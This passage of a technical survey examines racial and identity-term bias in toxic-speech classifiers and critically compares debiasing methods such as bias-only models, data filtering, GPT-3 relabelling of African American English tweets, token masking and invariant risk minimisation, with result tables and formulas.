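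It is less clear why the workers changed their answers. The instructions named the dialect and told workers that certain words, including the suffix "-ass", are considered harmless in AAE. Some workers may have learned something about the dialect, while others may have only done what the instructions suggested. Sap and colleagues add that about 75% of the workers were white and that some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. They report the effect only for AAE tweets, so it is unknown whether the extra instructions made workers more lenient in general. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, warns that such priming can sometimes feed annotators' prejudices.

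None of this rescues the original labels. If AAE speakers do consider these words harmless, workers who followed the instructions gave better answers, whatever their motive. A majority vote would not have fixed the problem either, because annotators who do not know the dialect tend to make the same mistake. (Beliefs matter as well as knowledge: annotators with more racist beliefs rated AAE as more toxic, according to *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021).)

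### Three kinds of trigger word

New labels are expensive, so a training method that could remove the bias from existing ones would be useful. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested several such methods on the Founta data. They dropped the spam and merged "hateful" with "abusive", leaving 32,000 toxic and 54,000 non-toxic tweets, and trained RoBERTa-large, a language model that was then among the best for this task.

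They measured bias against AAE with Blodgett and colleagues' model, and bias against particular words with a list that they split into three kinds:

| Kind of word | Examples | Correlation with the toxic label | Test tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-offensive identity mentions | "gay", "female", "Muslim" | 0.04 | 602 |
| Possibly offensive identity mentions | slurs, including reclaimed ones such as "queer" | 0.26 | 553 |
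| Possibly offensive non-identity words | swear words | 0.67 | 3,236 |

Identity terms barely predict toxicity in these tweets, unlike in the Wikipedia comments. Swear words predict it strongly, although people also swear for emphasis or to show closeness.

### Training beside a model that sees only the shortcut

The first remedy, from *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019), uses a small "bias-only" model whose only input is the suspected shortcut. Zhou and colleagues gave one such model only the counts of trigger words in a tweet, another only the counts of swear words, and a third only the dialect probabilities. They trained the main model together with the bias-only model, which they discarded before testing.

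The simplest version, known as a product of experts, multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the bias-only model gives every tweet with a swear word a 90% chance of being toxic, and the main model starts at 50%. The combined prediction is 90%. If the tweet is toxic, the loss is already small, so training does little to teach the main model the swear word. If the tweet is harmless, the combined model gives the correct label only a 10% chance, and the main model has to predict "harmless" with 90% probability to raise that to 50%. The main model therefore learns mostly from the tweets that the shortcut gets wrong.

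The product is justified only if, among tweets with the same label, the shortcut is independent of everything else in the text. That is doubtful for swearing, which goes with an informal style and particular topics. Clark and colleagues deliberately broke this assumption in an artificial three-way task, where a second clue showed when the shortcut was unreliable. The main model learned to cancel out the bias-only model and chose the shortcut's answer 22.5% of the time, compared with about 33% for an unbiased model.

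Zhou and colleagues used a version in which the main model learns how far to trust the shortcut for each tweet $x_i$:

$$\hat{p}_i = \text{softmax}\big(\log p_i + g(x_i)\log b_i\big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the main model's prediction, $b_i$ is the bias-only model's, and $g(x_i)$ is the learned trust. A value of 1 gives the simple product, and a value of 0 removes the bias-only model's effect. In the artificial task, this version gave the shortcut's answer 34.5% of the time, close to the ideal. But the main model could set $g$ to 0 everywhere and learn the shortcut itself. An extra penalty discourages this by raising the loss when the bias-only part contributes nearly equal probabilities for all labels. Clark and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty using their test data, which probably somewhat inflates their results for it.

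### Removing the easy examples

The second remedy removes very easy examples before training, on the assumption that they are the most likely to contain a shortcut, so it doesn't require a list of shortcuts. Zhou and colleagues tried two ways of finding these examples. Each time, they kept a third of the training data, with the same share of toxic tweets as the full set.

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, describe the first, AFLite. It starts from numerical representations of the texts that a language model has produced, then repeats these steps:

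1. Split the data at random many times, and each time train a simple linear classifier on one part and test it on the other.
2. For each example, compute the share of these tests in which the classifier predicted its label correctly.
3. Delete the examples with the highest shares, and start again with what is left until the dataset reaches its target size.

DataMaps, from Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, instead follows one model through training. After each of the $E$ passes over the data, it records the probability that the model gives to the example's label $y_i$. The average is the model's confidence:

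$$\hat{\mu}_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Variability is the standard deviation of the same probabilities. Easy examples have high confidence and low variability, hard ones have low confidence and low variability, and ambiguous ones have high variability. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that hard examples in their language-reasoning datasets were often mislabelled, which is a problem for anyone who wants to train only on those examples.

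### Results of debiased training and filtering

The table gives Zhou and colleagues' results on the Founta test set, averaged over three training runs. F1 combines the share of flagged tweets that are toxic with the share of toxic tweets the model flags. The last four columns are false positive rates, and a dash means they published no figure. The last row comes from the relabelling experiment described below.

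| Training method | Accuracy | F1 | Identity mentions | Slurs | Swear words | AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.2 | 92.3 | 10.2 | 85.7 | 64.7 | 16.8 |
| Bias-only model: swear words | 89.7 | 85.6 | 14.0 | 85.7 | 43.7 | – |
| Bias-only model: all trigger words | 90.4 | 86.9 | 11.2 | 71.4 | 44.6 | – |
| Bias-only model: dialect | – | 92.3 | – | – | – | 16.1 |
| Random third of the data | 94.1 | 92.2 | 9.3 | 83.3 | 67.2 | 16.7 |
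| AFLite | 93.9 | 91.9 | 11.3 | 85.7 | 68.0 | 16.8 |
| DataMaps, ambiguous third | 94.3 | 92.5 | 7.4 | 85.7 | 64.4 | 16.0 |
| DataMaps, hard third | 94.5 | 92.6 | 6.3 | 85.7 | 62.0 | 13.7 |
| DataMaps, easy third | 94.0 | 91.9 | 5.9 | 83.3 | 60.3 | 19.5 |
| AAE tweets relabelled | – | 91.6 | – | – | – | 12.7 |

Training the main models alongside a bias-only model cut false positives on swear words by about a third but lowered accuracy by around four points. When Zhou and colleagues added the bias-only models back for testing, accuracy returned to about 94.2%. So the main models had learned to classify comments without relying on swear words, but the labels depend heavily on swearing. Whether the lost accuracy matters depends on how many of those labels are correct.

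The slur column is close to useless because it appears to be based on only 14 harmless tweets. The steps between its values fit that count, which would make the apparent improvement from 85.7% to 71.4% a difference of two tweets.

AFLite did no better than a random third of the data on any of the false positive rates. Among the filters, the hard third did best on AAE and also gave the highest accuracy, possibly because annotators' mistakes about AAE are consistent. If they nearly always mark "yo ass" as abusive, a model learns this quickly, and the mislabelled examples count as easy. Training on the hard third would then leave out many of them, while training on the easy third would concentrate them, which fits its higher false positive rate of 19.5%.

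However, training data with a weaker correlation between swear words and the toxic label did not reliably produce a model with fewer false positives. In the easy third, that correlation was 0.77, higher than in the full data, yet the model trained on it made fewer false positives on swear words than ordinary training did. On the Davidson data, where 83% of tweets are toxic, training with the trigger-word model raised false positives on swear words from 63.6% to 72.7%.

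Zhou and colleagues left out adversarial training, which penalises a classifier for keeping information about dialect. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov had reported in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) that it substantially reduced false positives on AAE, but Zhou and colleagues considered the improvement small.

### Relabelling by translation

Their alternative was to correct the labels. They treated translation from AAE into white-aligned English as a counterfactual edit, assuming that changing a tweet's dialect should not change its label. No system existed for this translation, so they gave GPT-3, a 2020 language model, four example pairs and had it translate the AAE tweets in the training data. If a tweet was labelled "toxic" but a classifier classified its translation as non-toxic, they changed the label to "non-toxic".

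This changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic AAE tweets, or 12%. A model trained on the new labels had the lowest false positive rate on AAE, 12.7%, while its F1 fell by less than a point. It also had the smallest racial gap on 12,000 tweets whose authors had reported their race. The model trained on the original data flagged 12.6% of the tweets by African American authors and 7.2% of those by white authors, a ratio of 1.74. Relabelling reduced these rates to 10.6% and 6.9%, a ratio of 1.53. The model trained on the hard third, which had done well on dialect, had a ratio of 1.84. A method can evidently reduce one kind of "racial bias" and leave another in place. *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020) had already criticised studies of AAE for using the term with different meanings.

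### Do corrected labels beat debiased training?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that debiasing a model trained on biased labels is less effective than relabelling the data. If the labels are wrong, this is to be expected. Suppose 100 tweets use "ass" harmlessly and annotators have marked 80 of them as toxic. Any method that fits those labels is trained towards predicting toxicity about 80% of the time. A bias-only model for dialect can account only for the part of this that dialect alone predicts, and the main model still has to learn the rest from words like "ass". Filtering can delete some of the 80 tweets, but those that remain have the wrong label unless they are relabelled.

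Wrong labels also distort test scores, as in the example of 10,000 comments. Zhou and colleagues found many annotation errors in the test set and warn that F1 scores on it are not fully reliable. The small drop in F1 after relabelling could therefore be a real loss, or it could come from correct predictions being counted as errors because the labels are wrong.

The experiment is weaker evidence than the argument. On AAE, the hard third achieved about three quarters of the improvement that relabelling did, without any new labels. On self-reported race, a random third of the data had a ratio of 1.60, close to 1.53. If African American authors wrote about 9% of the 12,000 tweets, matching their share of the participants, the fall from 12.6% to 10.6% is only about 20 tweets.

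The study also lacks a control. The procedure only changed labels from toxic to non-toxic, and only for AAE tweets. Relabelling 954 randomly chosen toxic AAE tweets in the same way would probably also have made the model more lenient towards AAE. Zhou and colleagues' evidence that the translations identified the right tweets is their own check of 50 changed labels, of which they agreed with 84% on average. At that rate, about 150 of the 954 relabelled tweets were toxic.

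Some of those errors may come from the translations. GPT-3 turned "Retweet if you fuck with this!!!!" into "Retweet if you like this!", which keeps the meaning but removes both the dialect and the swear word. In three of the four example pairs, the translation also dropped "ass" or a variant of it. A model that softens language as it translates could make a real insult look harmless, and the classifier that scored the translations was trained on the disputed labels. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) checks translations more directly by having annotators compare each AAE tweet with its translation and say whether the meaning has changed. Newer models may translate better than GPT-3, but in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 18 of 19 models rated texts in AAE as more toxic.

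Zhou and colleagues call their method a proof of concept and strongly caution against using it in practice. They recommend translations written by people, and annotators who speak AAE or are experts in it. Later projects have moved in that direction, such as *ModelCitizens* (2025), which collected labels from 828 annotators inside and outside the groups the posts target. Choosing annotators by race alone may not be enough, since *Annotators with Attitudes* found that annotators' race did not affect how they rated AAE.

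More text without better labels is unlikely to solve the problem. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) point out that AAE is a variety of English, the language with the most data, and conclude that the problem comes partly from what classifiers learn from the data.

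## Sorting words into genuine and spurious cues

Most remedies so far rely on a list of suspect words that researchers wrote by hand. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, tried to automate the sorting by training a second classifier to label each word as genuine (a core feature) or spurious.

### Comparing sentences that differ in one word

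Their method has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, in this case a logistic regression on word counts.
2. Pick out the words with the largest weights.
3. For each sentence that contains such a word, find the most similar sentence that does not. The comparison covers only the five words on either side, which the language model BERT converts into numbers.
4. Compute the word's average effect on the label, along with other features such as how similar the matches were.
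5. Label some of the words by hand as spurious or genuine, train a second logistic regression on them, and apply it to the rest.

If $N$ sentences contain the word $w$, and $s^*$ is the closest match for sentence $s$, the average effect is

$$\tau_w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s \ni w} (y_s - y_{s^*}),$$

where $y$ is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. Here are two words from film reviews, where 1 means a positive review:

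| Step | "refreshing" | "Spielberg" |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier | Predicts a positive review | Predicts a positive review |
| Sentence with the word | "it's refreshing to see a movie that" (positive) | "smoothly under the direction of spielberg" (positive) |
| Closest match | "it's rare to see a movie that" (negative) | "it works under the direction of kevin" (positive) |
| Difference in labels | 1 − (−1) = 2 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
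| Second classifier | Probably genuine | Probably spurious |

A single pair is weak evidence of a word's effect. The phrase "It's rare to see a movie that" is not negative in itself, so the label presumably came from the rest of the sentence, which the comparison ignores. Averaging over many pairs reduces this noise, but Wang and Culotta found that genuine and spurious words could still have very similar average effects, so they added the other features. For film reviews, the second classifier gave the average similarity of the matches a weight of 1.3, compared with only 0.8 for the effect itself.

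Perhaps similarity matters so much because "refreshing" fits into many ordinary sentences, while a director's name appears in more specific ones. If so, the second classifier also relies on a shortcut and may treat a word as spurious because its context is unusual.

### How well the sorting worked

Wang and Culotta tested the method on two review datasets and two toxicity datasets. The AUC measures how well the second classifier sorted the words. The last column shows the AUC when they trained that classifier on words from the other dataset for the same task.

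| Dataset | Sentences or tweets | Words labelled spurious | Words labelled genuine | AUC, same dataset | AUC, other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 10,662 | 90 | 174 | 0.776 | 0.741 |
| Kindle reviews | 20,232 | 119 | 100 | 0.657 | 0.699 |
| Toxic comments | 15,216 | 40 | 73 | 0.823 | 0.726 |
| Toxic tweets | 6,774 | 72 | 45 | 0.686 | 0.744 |

The paper describes the method as needing 200 to 300 labelled words, but the toxicity datasets had only 113 and 117. With so few words, each AUC for toxicity has a standard error of roughly 0.05, so it is hard to tell whether transfer helped or hurt. The paper's text also reports a 6% loss for tweets, while its table shows a gain of about that size. Transfer at least did not fail, so it could spare people from labelling words for every new dataset.

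They then deleted words from the first classifier, starting with those most likely to be spurious, and measured the effect on sentences where the shortcut misleads, such as a negative review that mentions Spielberg. Performance on these sentences rose by up to 20% for film reviews and toxic comments and by up to 30% for Kindle reviews and tweets. Performance fell by about 20% on review sentences where the shortcut helps, and declined gradually on all review sentences together.

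The gains for toxicity are less impressive than they look, because the misleading sentences in those datasets are all non-toxic, so deleting almost any word that predicts toxicity will improve accuracy on them. The fair comparison is with deleting words in random order. Wang and Culotta report a substantial advantage over random deletion for film reviews, but for toxicity they say only that the methods behave differently.

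### When annotators create the effect

The matching step estimates a word's effect on the labels, including labels that are wrong. In the example of 10,000 comments, one annotator's habit accounts for 40 of the toxic labels on the 200 comments containing "gay". Suppose the word has no other effect and every comment has a perfect match. Then 160 pairs have equal labels and 40 differ by 2, so the average estimated effect is 0.4 instead of 0, which makes "gay" look more like a genuine cue.

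Something like this may have happened in Civil Comments. *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers* (Bansal and Sharma, 2023) estimated word effects with a method that gives extra weight to comments where the word is unexpected. By its estimate, "gay" raised the chance of a toxic label by about 22 percentage points, compared with 15 for "racist", 13 for "black" and almost nothing for "guys".

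They suggest that annotator bias may explain the results for "gay" and "black". The results could also arise because some commenters use "gay" as an insult, or because the method did not fully account for the surrounding words. The estimate cannot distinguish between these explanations, and because it uses merged labels, it cannot identify the annotators responsible for any bias. Treating it as evidence of bias requires assuming that the effect should be zero.

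### Marking cues by hand on four platforms

Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, left that judgement to people. They used hate-speech datasets from Reddit, Twitter, Gab (a social network popular with the far right) and Stormfront (a white supremacist forum). For each token, meaning a word or a fragment of one, they computed the pointwise mutual information with the hateful class:

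$$PMI(t, c) = \log \frac{p(t, c)}{p(t)\,p(c)}$$

This compares how often the token $t$ and the class $c$ occur together to how often they would if they were independent. In the example of 10,000 comments, 55% of those containing "gay" are toxic, compared with 10% of all comments, so the ratio is 5.5 and its natural logarithm is about 1.7. Ramponi and Tonelli rescaled the scores and averaged them over the four platforms. This lowered the ranking of cues that are predictive on only one platform, such as "RT" (for "retweet"), the third strongest predictor of hate on Twitter.

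Two annotators with experience in hate-speech work then marked whether each of the top 200 tokens was potentially hateful and whether it referred to a minority identity, using five example posts per token. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level) was 0.69 before they discussed their differences and 0.83 afterwards. The final lists contain 40 spurious identity tokens, such as "Muslim" and "gay", and 82 other spurious tokens, such as "people", "country" and the plural ending "-s".

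Next, they trained BERT on each platform and tested it on all four. In some versions they removed the spurious tokens from the training posts, and in others they masked each one with the same placeholder. They left the test posts unchanged. The table shows averages in per cent, with false positive rates for posts that contain a spurious identity token.

| Change to the training posts | F1, same platform | False positives, same platform | F1, other platforms | False positives, other platforms |
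|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6 | 17.4 | 64.0 | 23.6 |
| Identity tokens removed | 72.0 | 13.3 | 62.6 | 17.2 |
| Identity tokens masked | 72.3 | 9.1 | 62.0 | 11.8 |
| Other spurious tokens removed | 72.7 | 18.0 | 63.9 | 25.6 |
| Other spurious tokens masked | 72.8 | 16.5 | 63.9 | 23.2 |

Masking identity tokens halved the false positives and lowered F1 by one to two points. The largest improvement was for a model trained on Twitter and tested on Stormfront, whose false positive rate fell from 40% to 12%, while its F1 fell from 67.7 to 63.1. Masking worked better than removing the tokens, perhaps because the model learns to associate the placeholder with hate, and the placeholder never appears in a test post. If the word is removed, the model may associate the neighbouring words with hate instead.

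Removing or masking the other spurious tokens barely helped models work on new platforms. Ramponi and Tonelli had expected it to help, and they conclude that achieving that goal takes more complex methods. Many of these tokens are word endings, so they may have been weak shortcuts to begin with.

They did not report how often the models missed hateful posts containing an identity token. Some of the loss in F1 could come from missed attacks on the groups that the masking is meant to protect.

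### Penalising the importance of identity terms

Instead of hiding identity terms, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, left them in the text and discouraged the classifier from relying on them by themselves. They collected 25 such terms from the strongest cues in a simple classifier trained on Gab posts. They then trained BERT with an added penalty:

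$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}' + \alpha \sum_{w \in x \cap S} [\phi(w)]^2$$

$\mathcal{L}'$ is the ordinary loss, $S$ is the list of identity terms, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. $\phi(w)$ is the importance of the term $w$ in the post $x$:

$$\phi(w) = \mathbb{E}\,[s(x) - s(x \setminus w)]$$

Here $s$ is the classifier's score for "hate" minus its score for "not hate", and $x \setminus w$ is the post with the term blanked out. The average is over versions of the post in which a language model has rewritten the words around $w$. A term that raises the score regardless of the surrounding words therefore gets a large penalty. If a term raises the score in some contexts and lowers it in others, the average can be close to zero, and the classifier can still use the combination of term and context.

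To measure false positives, Kennedy and colleagues collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contain the terms and assumed that none were hate speech. They trained each version ten times on Gab posts. All figures are percentages.

| Training method | Recall, Gab | F1, Gab | Accuracy, news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.8 | 67.9 | 77.8 |
| Identity terms deleted | 60.1 | 63.4 | 89.8 |
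| Penalty, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 69.0 | 69.5 | 83.2 |
| Penalty, $\alpha = 1$ | 69.4 | 66.7 | 90.1 |
| Simpler penalty, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 69.7 | 64.1 | 89.4 |

Deleting the terms from both training and test posts reduced false alarms but also reduced recall, the share of hateful posts that the classifier finds. The stronger penalty reduced false alarms just as much without reducing recall. On Stormfront there was less room for improvement, because the classifier already labelled 92.3% of the news articles correctly with ordinary training. The stronger penalty raised this to 95.4%.

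The simpler penalty blanks out the term without rewriting its neighbours. It should make the classifier rely less on the term even in a hateful context, yet its recall was as high as the full method's. Its F1 was lower because it flagged more harmless Gab posts. The full method is probably better, but the recall figures do not support the idea that this is because it lets the classifier use context.

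The penalty also changed which words most influenced the classifier. "Muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking, and words such as "poisoned" and "infection" entered the top 20, which Kennedy and colleagues take as a sign that the model had learned from context. But "stayed" and "ought" also entered the top 20, so some of the new cues may be no better than the old ones.

### Forgetting which group a comment mentions

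Schäfer, Heid and Klinger (2024), in *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection*, adjusted the model's internal representation of a comment instead of targeting particular words. They wanted the representation to show that a comment mentions a group, but not which group. A classifier trained on abuse of Muslims might then recognise the same abuse of a group missing from its training data.

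They trained BERT on 100,000 Civil Comments with four classifiers attached. One predicted toxicity. The others predicted whether the comment mentions any group, which kind (such as religion) and which of 24 groups. The encoder, which is the part of the model that produces the representation, has parameters $\theta$ and learns from all four losses $J$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\frac{\partial J_{tox}}{\partial \theta} - \lambda_1 \frac{\partial J_{any}}{\partial \theta} - \lambda_2 \frac{\partial J_{kind}}{\partial \theta} - \lambda_3 \frac{\partial J_{which}}{\partial \theta}\right)$$

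Here $\eta$ is the size of each training step. The encoder learns to keep a piece of information when $\lambda$ is negative and to make it harder to predict when $\lambda$ is positive, because a positive value reverses the training signal. The main version used $\lambda = -1$ for the presence of a group and $0.25$ for the other two.

Two of the results were negative:

- Training the encoder to register that a comment mentions a group did not improve toxicity detection. F1 was 0.63, compared with 0.64 for ordinary training.
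- The corrected models did no better on average on nine other datasets. Ordinary training reached an average F1 of 0.61 and the main version 0.60.

The positive result came from a test in which Schäfer and colleagues removed all comments mentioning religion from the training data. On test comments that mentioned religion, F1 rose from 0.57 to 0.58 for the main version and to 0.59 for a version that unlearned only the specific group. On the remaining comments, F1 fell by 0.02 and 0.01 respectively. They conclude that their correction improves generalisation, but they ran each model only once, and differences this small could be due to chance.

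The main version also probably removed little information about the group. The classifier that identified the group reached an F1 of 0.08 on this version's representation and 0.07 on the ordinary model's. The score was 0.10 for a model trained to detect whether a group was present, without any unlearning. The reversed signal seems to have mostly cancelled information that the other part of the training had added.

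### One word in two roles

Word lists, masks and penalties all treat a word as spurious wherever it appears, but whether an identity term affects the label depends on the sentence. The word "Muslim" has no bearing on the label of "My dentist is a Muslim", but it decides the label of "We should get rid of every Muslim in this town". If "rat" replaced "Muslim" in the second sentence, the sentence would be about pest control and would no longer be toxic.

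The probability of necessity, from Joshi and colleagues, fits this case if it is computed separately for each sentence. It is zero in the sentence about the dentist and high in the threat. They give a similar example with "Titanic", which is usually irrelevant in a film review but matters a great deal in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic". Classifying each word only once as genuine or spurious averages over such cases and will be wrong for some of them.

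How much this matters depends on what the classifier has to detect. An insult is toxic whoever it targets, which may be why F1 barely changed when Schäfer and colleagues made a classifier unlearn the presence of a group. Under Ramponi and Tonelli's definition, hate speech must target a protected group or one of its members, so a classifier needs information about the group to identify it. Consistent with this, deleting identity terms lowered recall on Gab, although it raised recall slightly on Stormfront.

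Violent words are equally hard to sort. The annotators for Ramponi and Tonelli counted "kill" as an authentic cue for hate but "murdered" and "burn" as spurious ones. Bansal and Sharma argue that a classifier should give such a word its true effect rather than none. They tested this on a sample of Civil Comments chosen to exaggerate the link between "kill" and toxicity. Overall accuracy was 79.7% when they trained towards the estimated effect and 78.9% when they trained towards zero. Both classifiers still flagged about nine in ten harmless comments containing "kill", so getting a word's average effect right does little to prevent errors on comments where the word is misleading.

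In the Founta tweets, the strongest single cue for hate was a fragment of the in-group spelling of the N-word. This spelling accounts for most of the link between African American English (AAE) and the label "hateful" in that dataset. Ramponi and Tonelli class reclaimed slurs as authentic cues, so they neither removed nor masked this one, which leaves the link in place.

Marking the slur as spurious would create a different error. The classifier would stop flagging friends who greet each other with the word, but it would also be more likely to miss a stranger who uses it as an insult. The right label depends on who is speaking to whom, which a word list cannot record and which moderators often do not know either. (Lists of single words also miss phrases that predict the label only as a whole, which other methods search for automatically.)

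### The people who sort the words

People who mark words as spurious are annotators too, and have the same blind spots as people who label comments. Wang and Culotta's two annotators agreed on 96% of words and differed mainly when only one of them knew a slang term or abbreviation. As with the AAE labels, agreement can also hide a shared mistake. In the tweets, for example, the five words that the second classifier ranked as most genuine included "ass".

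Experts also disagree. Ramponi and Tonelli used a list of harmless identity terms that includes "queer", but Zhou and colleagues grouped the word with slurs. A mistake in sorting a word affects more of the training data than a wrong label on one comment. In the example of 10,000 comments, a decision about "gay" affects how the classifier learns from all 200 comments that contain it.

Sorting words without human judgement can give worse results. Schäfer and colleagues built an automatic version of Ramponi and Tonelli's method for comparison. The automatic version hid every word closely associated with one of the 24 groups, 751 words in total, including "world" and "Europe". F1 for toxicity fell from 0.64 to 0.55.

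Outsiders, including speakers of AAE, can at least check a list of 200 words, which they could hardly do with 100,000 labelled comments. Ramponi and Tonelli published the tokens on which their annotators still disagreed after discussion. They also propose that anyone releasing a dataset list at least its ten strongest cues for each class of interest, along with the class definition and the method used to find the cues.

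## Looking for cues that hold across environments: Civil Comments and later tests

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a method for finding one classifier that is the best possible in every training environment. Environments are parts of the training data in which spurious features relate to the label differently. IRM needs at least two of them, but it does not require anyone to sort words into genuine and spurious cues.

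Suppose the environments are two news sites of equal size, and half the comments on each are toxic. On the first site, mentions of Muslims agree with the label 70% of the time, which means that a comment either mentions Muslims and is toxic or does neither. On the second site they agree 90% of the time. An insult, the core cue, agrees with the label 80% of the time on both. A logistic regression with a single cue gives it a weight equal to the logarithm of the odds that the cue is right:

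| Cue | Best weight, site 1 | Best weight, site 2 | Best weight, both sites pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention of Muslims | 0.85 | 2.20 | 1.39 |
| Insult | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

Ordinary training uses the pooled data, where both cues are right 80% of the time. The difference between them appears only when the data is separated by site.

### The two-level objective and its practical version

IRM splits the model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns a comment into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a score:

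$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{such that} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\tilde{w}} R^e(\tilde{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e \in \mathcal{E}$$

$\mathcal{E}$ is the set of training environments, $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, and $w \circ \Phi$ means applying $\Phi$ and then $w$. Under the condition on the right, no other classifier $\tilde{w}$ using the same features may have a lower loss than $w$ in any environment. A representation that captures only whether a comment mentions Muslims fails this condition, because the best weight is 0.85 on one site and 2.20 on the other.

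Checking every rival classifier at each step of training is impractical. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) therefore introduced a simpler version called IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \, \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

Here $\Phi$ produces the score, and $w$ is a multiplier fixed at 1. The gradient $\nabla$ is the rate at which the loss in environment $e$ would change if every score were scaled up slightly. It is zero if no small rescaling would reduce the loss. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

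A weight of 1.39 on the mention of Muslims makes the scores too large for the first site and too small for the second. The gradients are 0.14 and −0.14, and their squares sum to 0.038. For the insult, both gradients are zero. The table also includes a classifier that gives both cues a weight of 1.39, which is what ordinary training would produce if the two cues' errors were independent.

| Cues used | Loss, both sites | Squared gradients | Total, $\lambda = 10$ | Total, $\lambda = 100$ |
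|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention only | 1.00 | 0.038 | 1.38 | 4.84 |
| Insult only | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.009 | 0.83 | 1.60 |

So a weak penalty favours using both cues, and a strong one favours using the insult alone. Even with $\lambda = 100$, the best classifier would keep some weight on the mention, because a very small weight lowers the loss more than it raises the penalty.

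The penalty also depends on how different the sites are. If the mention agreed with the label 75% of the time at one site and 85% at the other, the squared gradients for the first classifier would be a quarter as large. Two environments may be too few for real comments, which contain many shortcuts. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) cites a result by Rosenfeld and colleagues that IRMv1 is guaranteed to find the invariant classifier if there are more environments than spurious features.

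### Civil Comments with a reversed test set

In *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020) tested invariant risk minimization (IRM) on comments with identity labels from the Civil Comments dataset. They ran separate experiments for mentions of black people, Muslims, LGBTQ people, and people with mental illnesses or learning disabilities.

In each experiment they sampled comments so that half were toxic and half mentioned the group. The mention matched the toxicity label for 80% of comments in one training environment and 90% in the other. In the test set it matched for only 10%, so a classifier that treated the mention as a sign of toxicity would get most comments wrong. They converted the comments to numbers with a pretrained language model and trained logistic regressions on them, with and without the IRMv1 penalty.

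The table shows percentages averaged over ten runs. The equalised odds distance compares comments that mention the group with comments that don't, averaging the gap in false positive rates and the gap in false negative rates. A distance of zero means both rates are the same for the two sets of comments.

| Group mentioned | Accuracy, data like the training data: ERM / IRM | Accuracy, reversed data: ERM / IRM | Equalised odds distance, reversed data: ERM / IRM |
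|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 85.3 / 80.6 | 48.2 / 58.1 | 49.6 / 29.8 |
| Muslims | 84.7 / 81.1 | 48.6 / 57.0 | 48.8 / 32.5 |
| LGBTQ people | 84.4 / 78.7 | 55.7 / 60.5 | 38.2 / 23.6 |
| Mental illness or learning disability | 83.0 / 80.3 | 63.0 / 62.5 | 26.9 / 25.0 |

IRM was more accurate than ordinary training on the reversed data for three of the four groups, and its error rates were more even for all four. Its accuracy was still only 57% to 62%, on a test set where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. To estimate how well a classifier could do without the shortcut, Adragna and colleagues trained one on comments that mention no group, and it reached 80.3%. For the three groups where IRM helped, it closed between a fifth and a third of the gap between ordinary training and that figure.

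IRM also lost 18 to 24 points between the two kinds of data, which should not happen if a classifier ignores the group mention. But it relied on the mention less than the ordinarily trained model did. When Adragna and colleagues gave both models the mention as an extra input, accuracy on the reversed data fell by 8 to 16 points with ordinary training and by 2 to 6 with IRM.

These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Adragna and colleagues chose the training settings for both methods partly by their accuracy on the reversed test set. Someone building a real moderation tool would not have that set to tune on.

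### Stable cues that are not core cues

Adragna and colleagues suspected that the IRM classifier had instead learned to use comment length. To test this, they represented each comment by either the sum or the average of its word vectors, which are lists of numbers standing for the meanings of words. The sum tends to grow with comment length, while the average does not. On the reversed data, IRM was right 62.3% of the time with sums and 50.0% with averages, so they concluded that length was the stable cue.

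The conclusion is plausible, since Dixon and colleagues had already found that toxic comments on Wikipedia tend to be short, but the test is weaker evidence for it than it appears. The averaged vectors still reflect which words a comment contains, including insults, so a classifier using them should have done better than chance. A classifier that gives every comment the same answer would also score 50% with no variation between runs, so training may have failed with the averaged vectors.

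IRM would not stop a classifier from using comment length, because its penalty depends only on whether a cue relates to the label in the same way across the training environments. If toxic comments are short on both news sites, the classifier can use length without being penalized, even though shortening a polite comment doesn't make it abusive. Adragna and colleagues expect their classifier to do worse on Twitter, which limits the length of every post.

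IRM can fail to remove annotators' habits for the same reason. If an annotator who marks every comment containing "gay" as toxic labels comments from both sites, the habit may be equally strong on both, and the penalty then won't discourage the classifier from relying on it. For IRM to help, the environments would have to differ in who labelled the data, as they would if each annotator were treated as an environment.

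### Hiding words whose meaning depends on the environment

Chuang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization*, applied the same idea to the choice of words that a classifier gets to see. They trained three models together:

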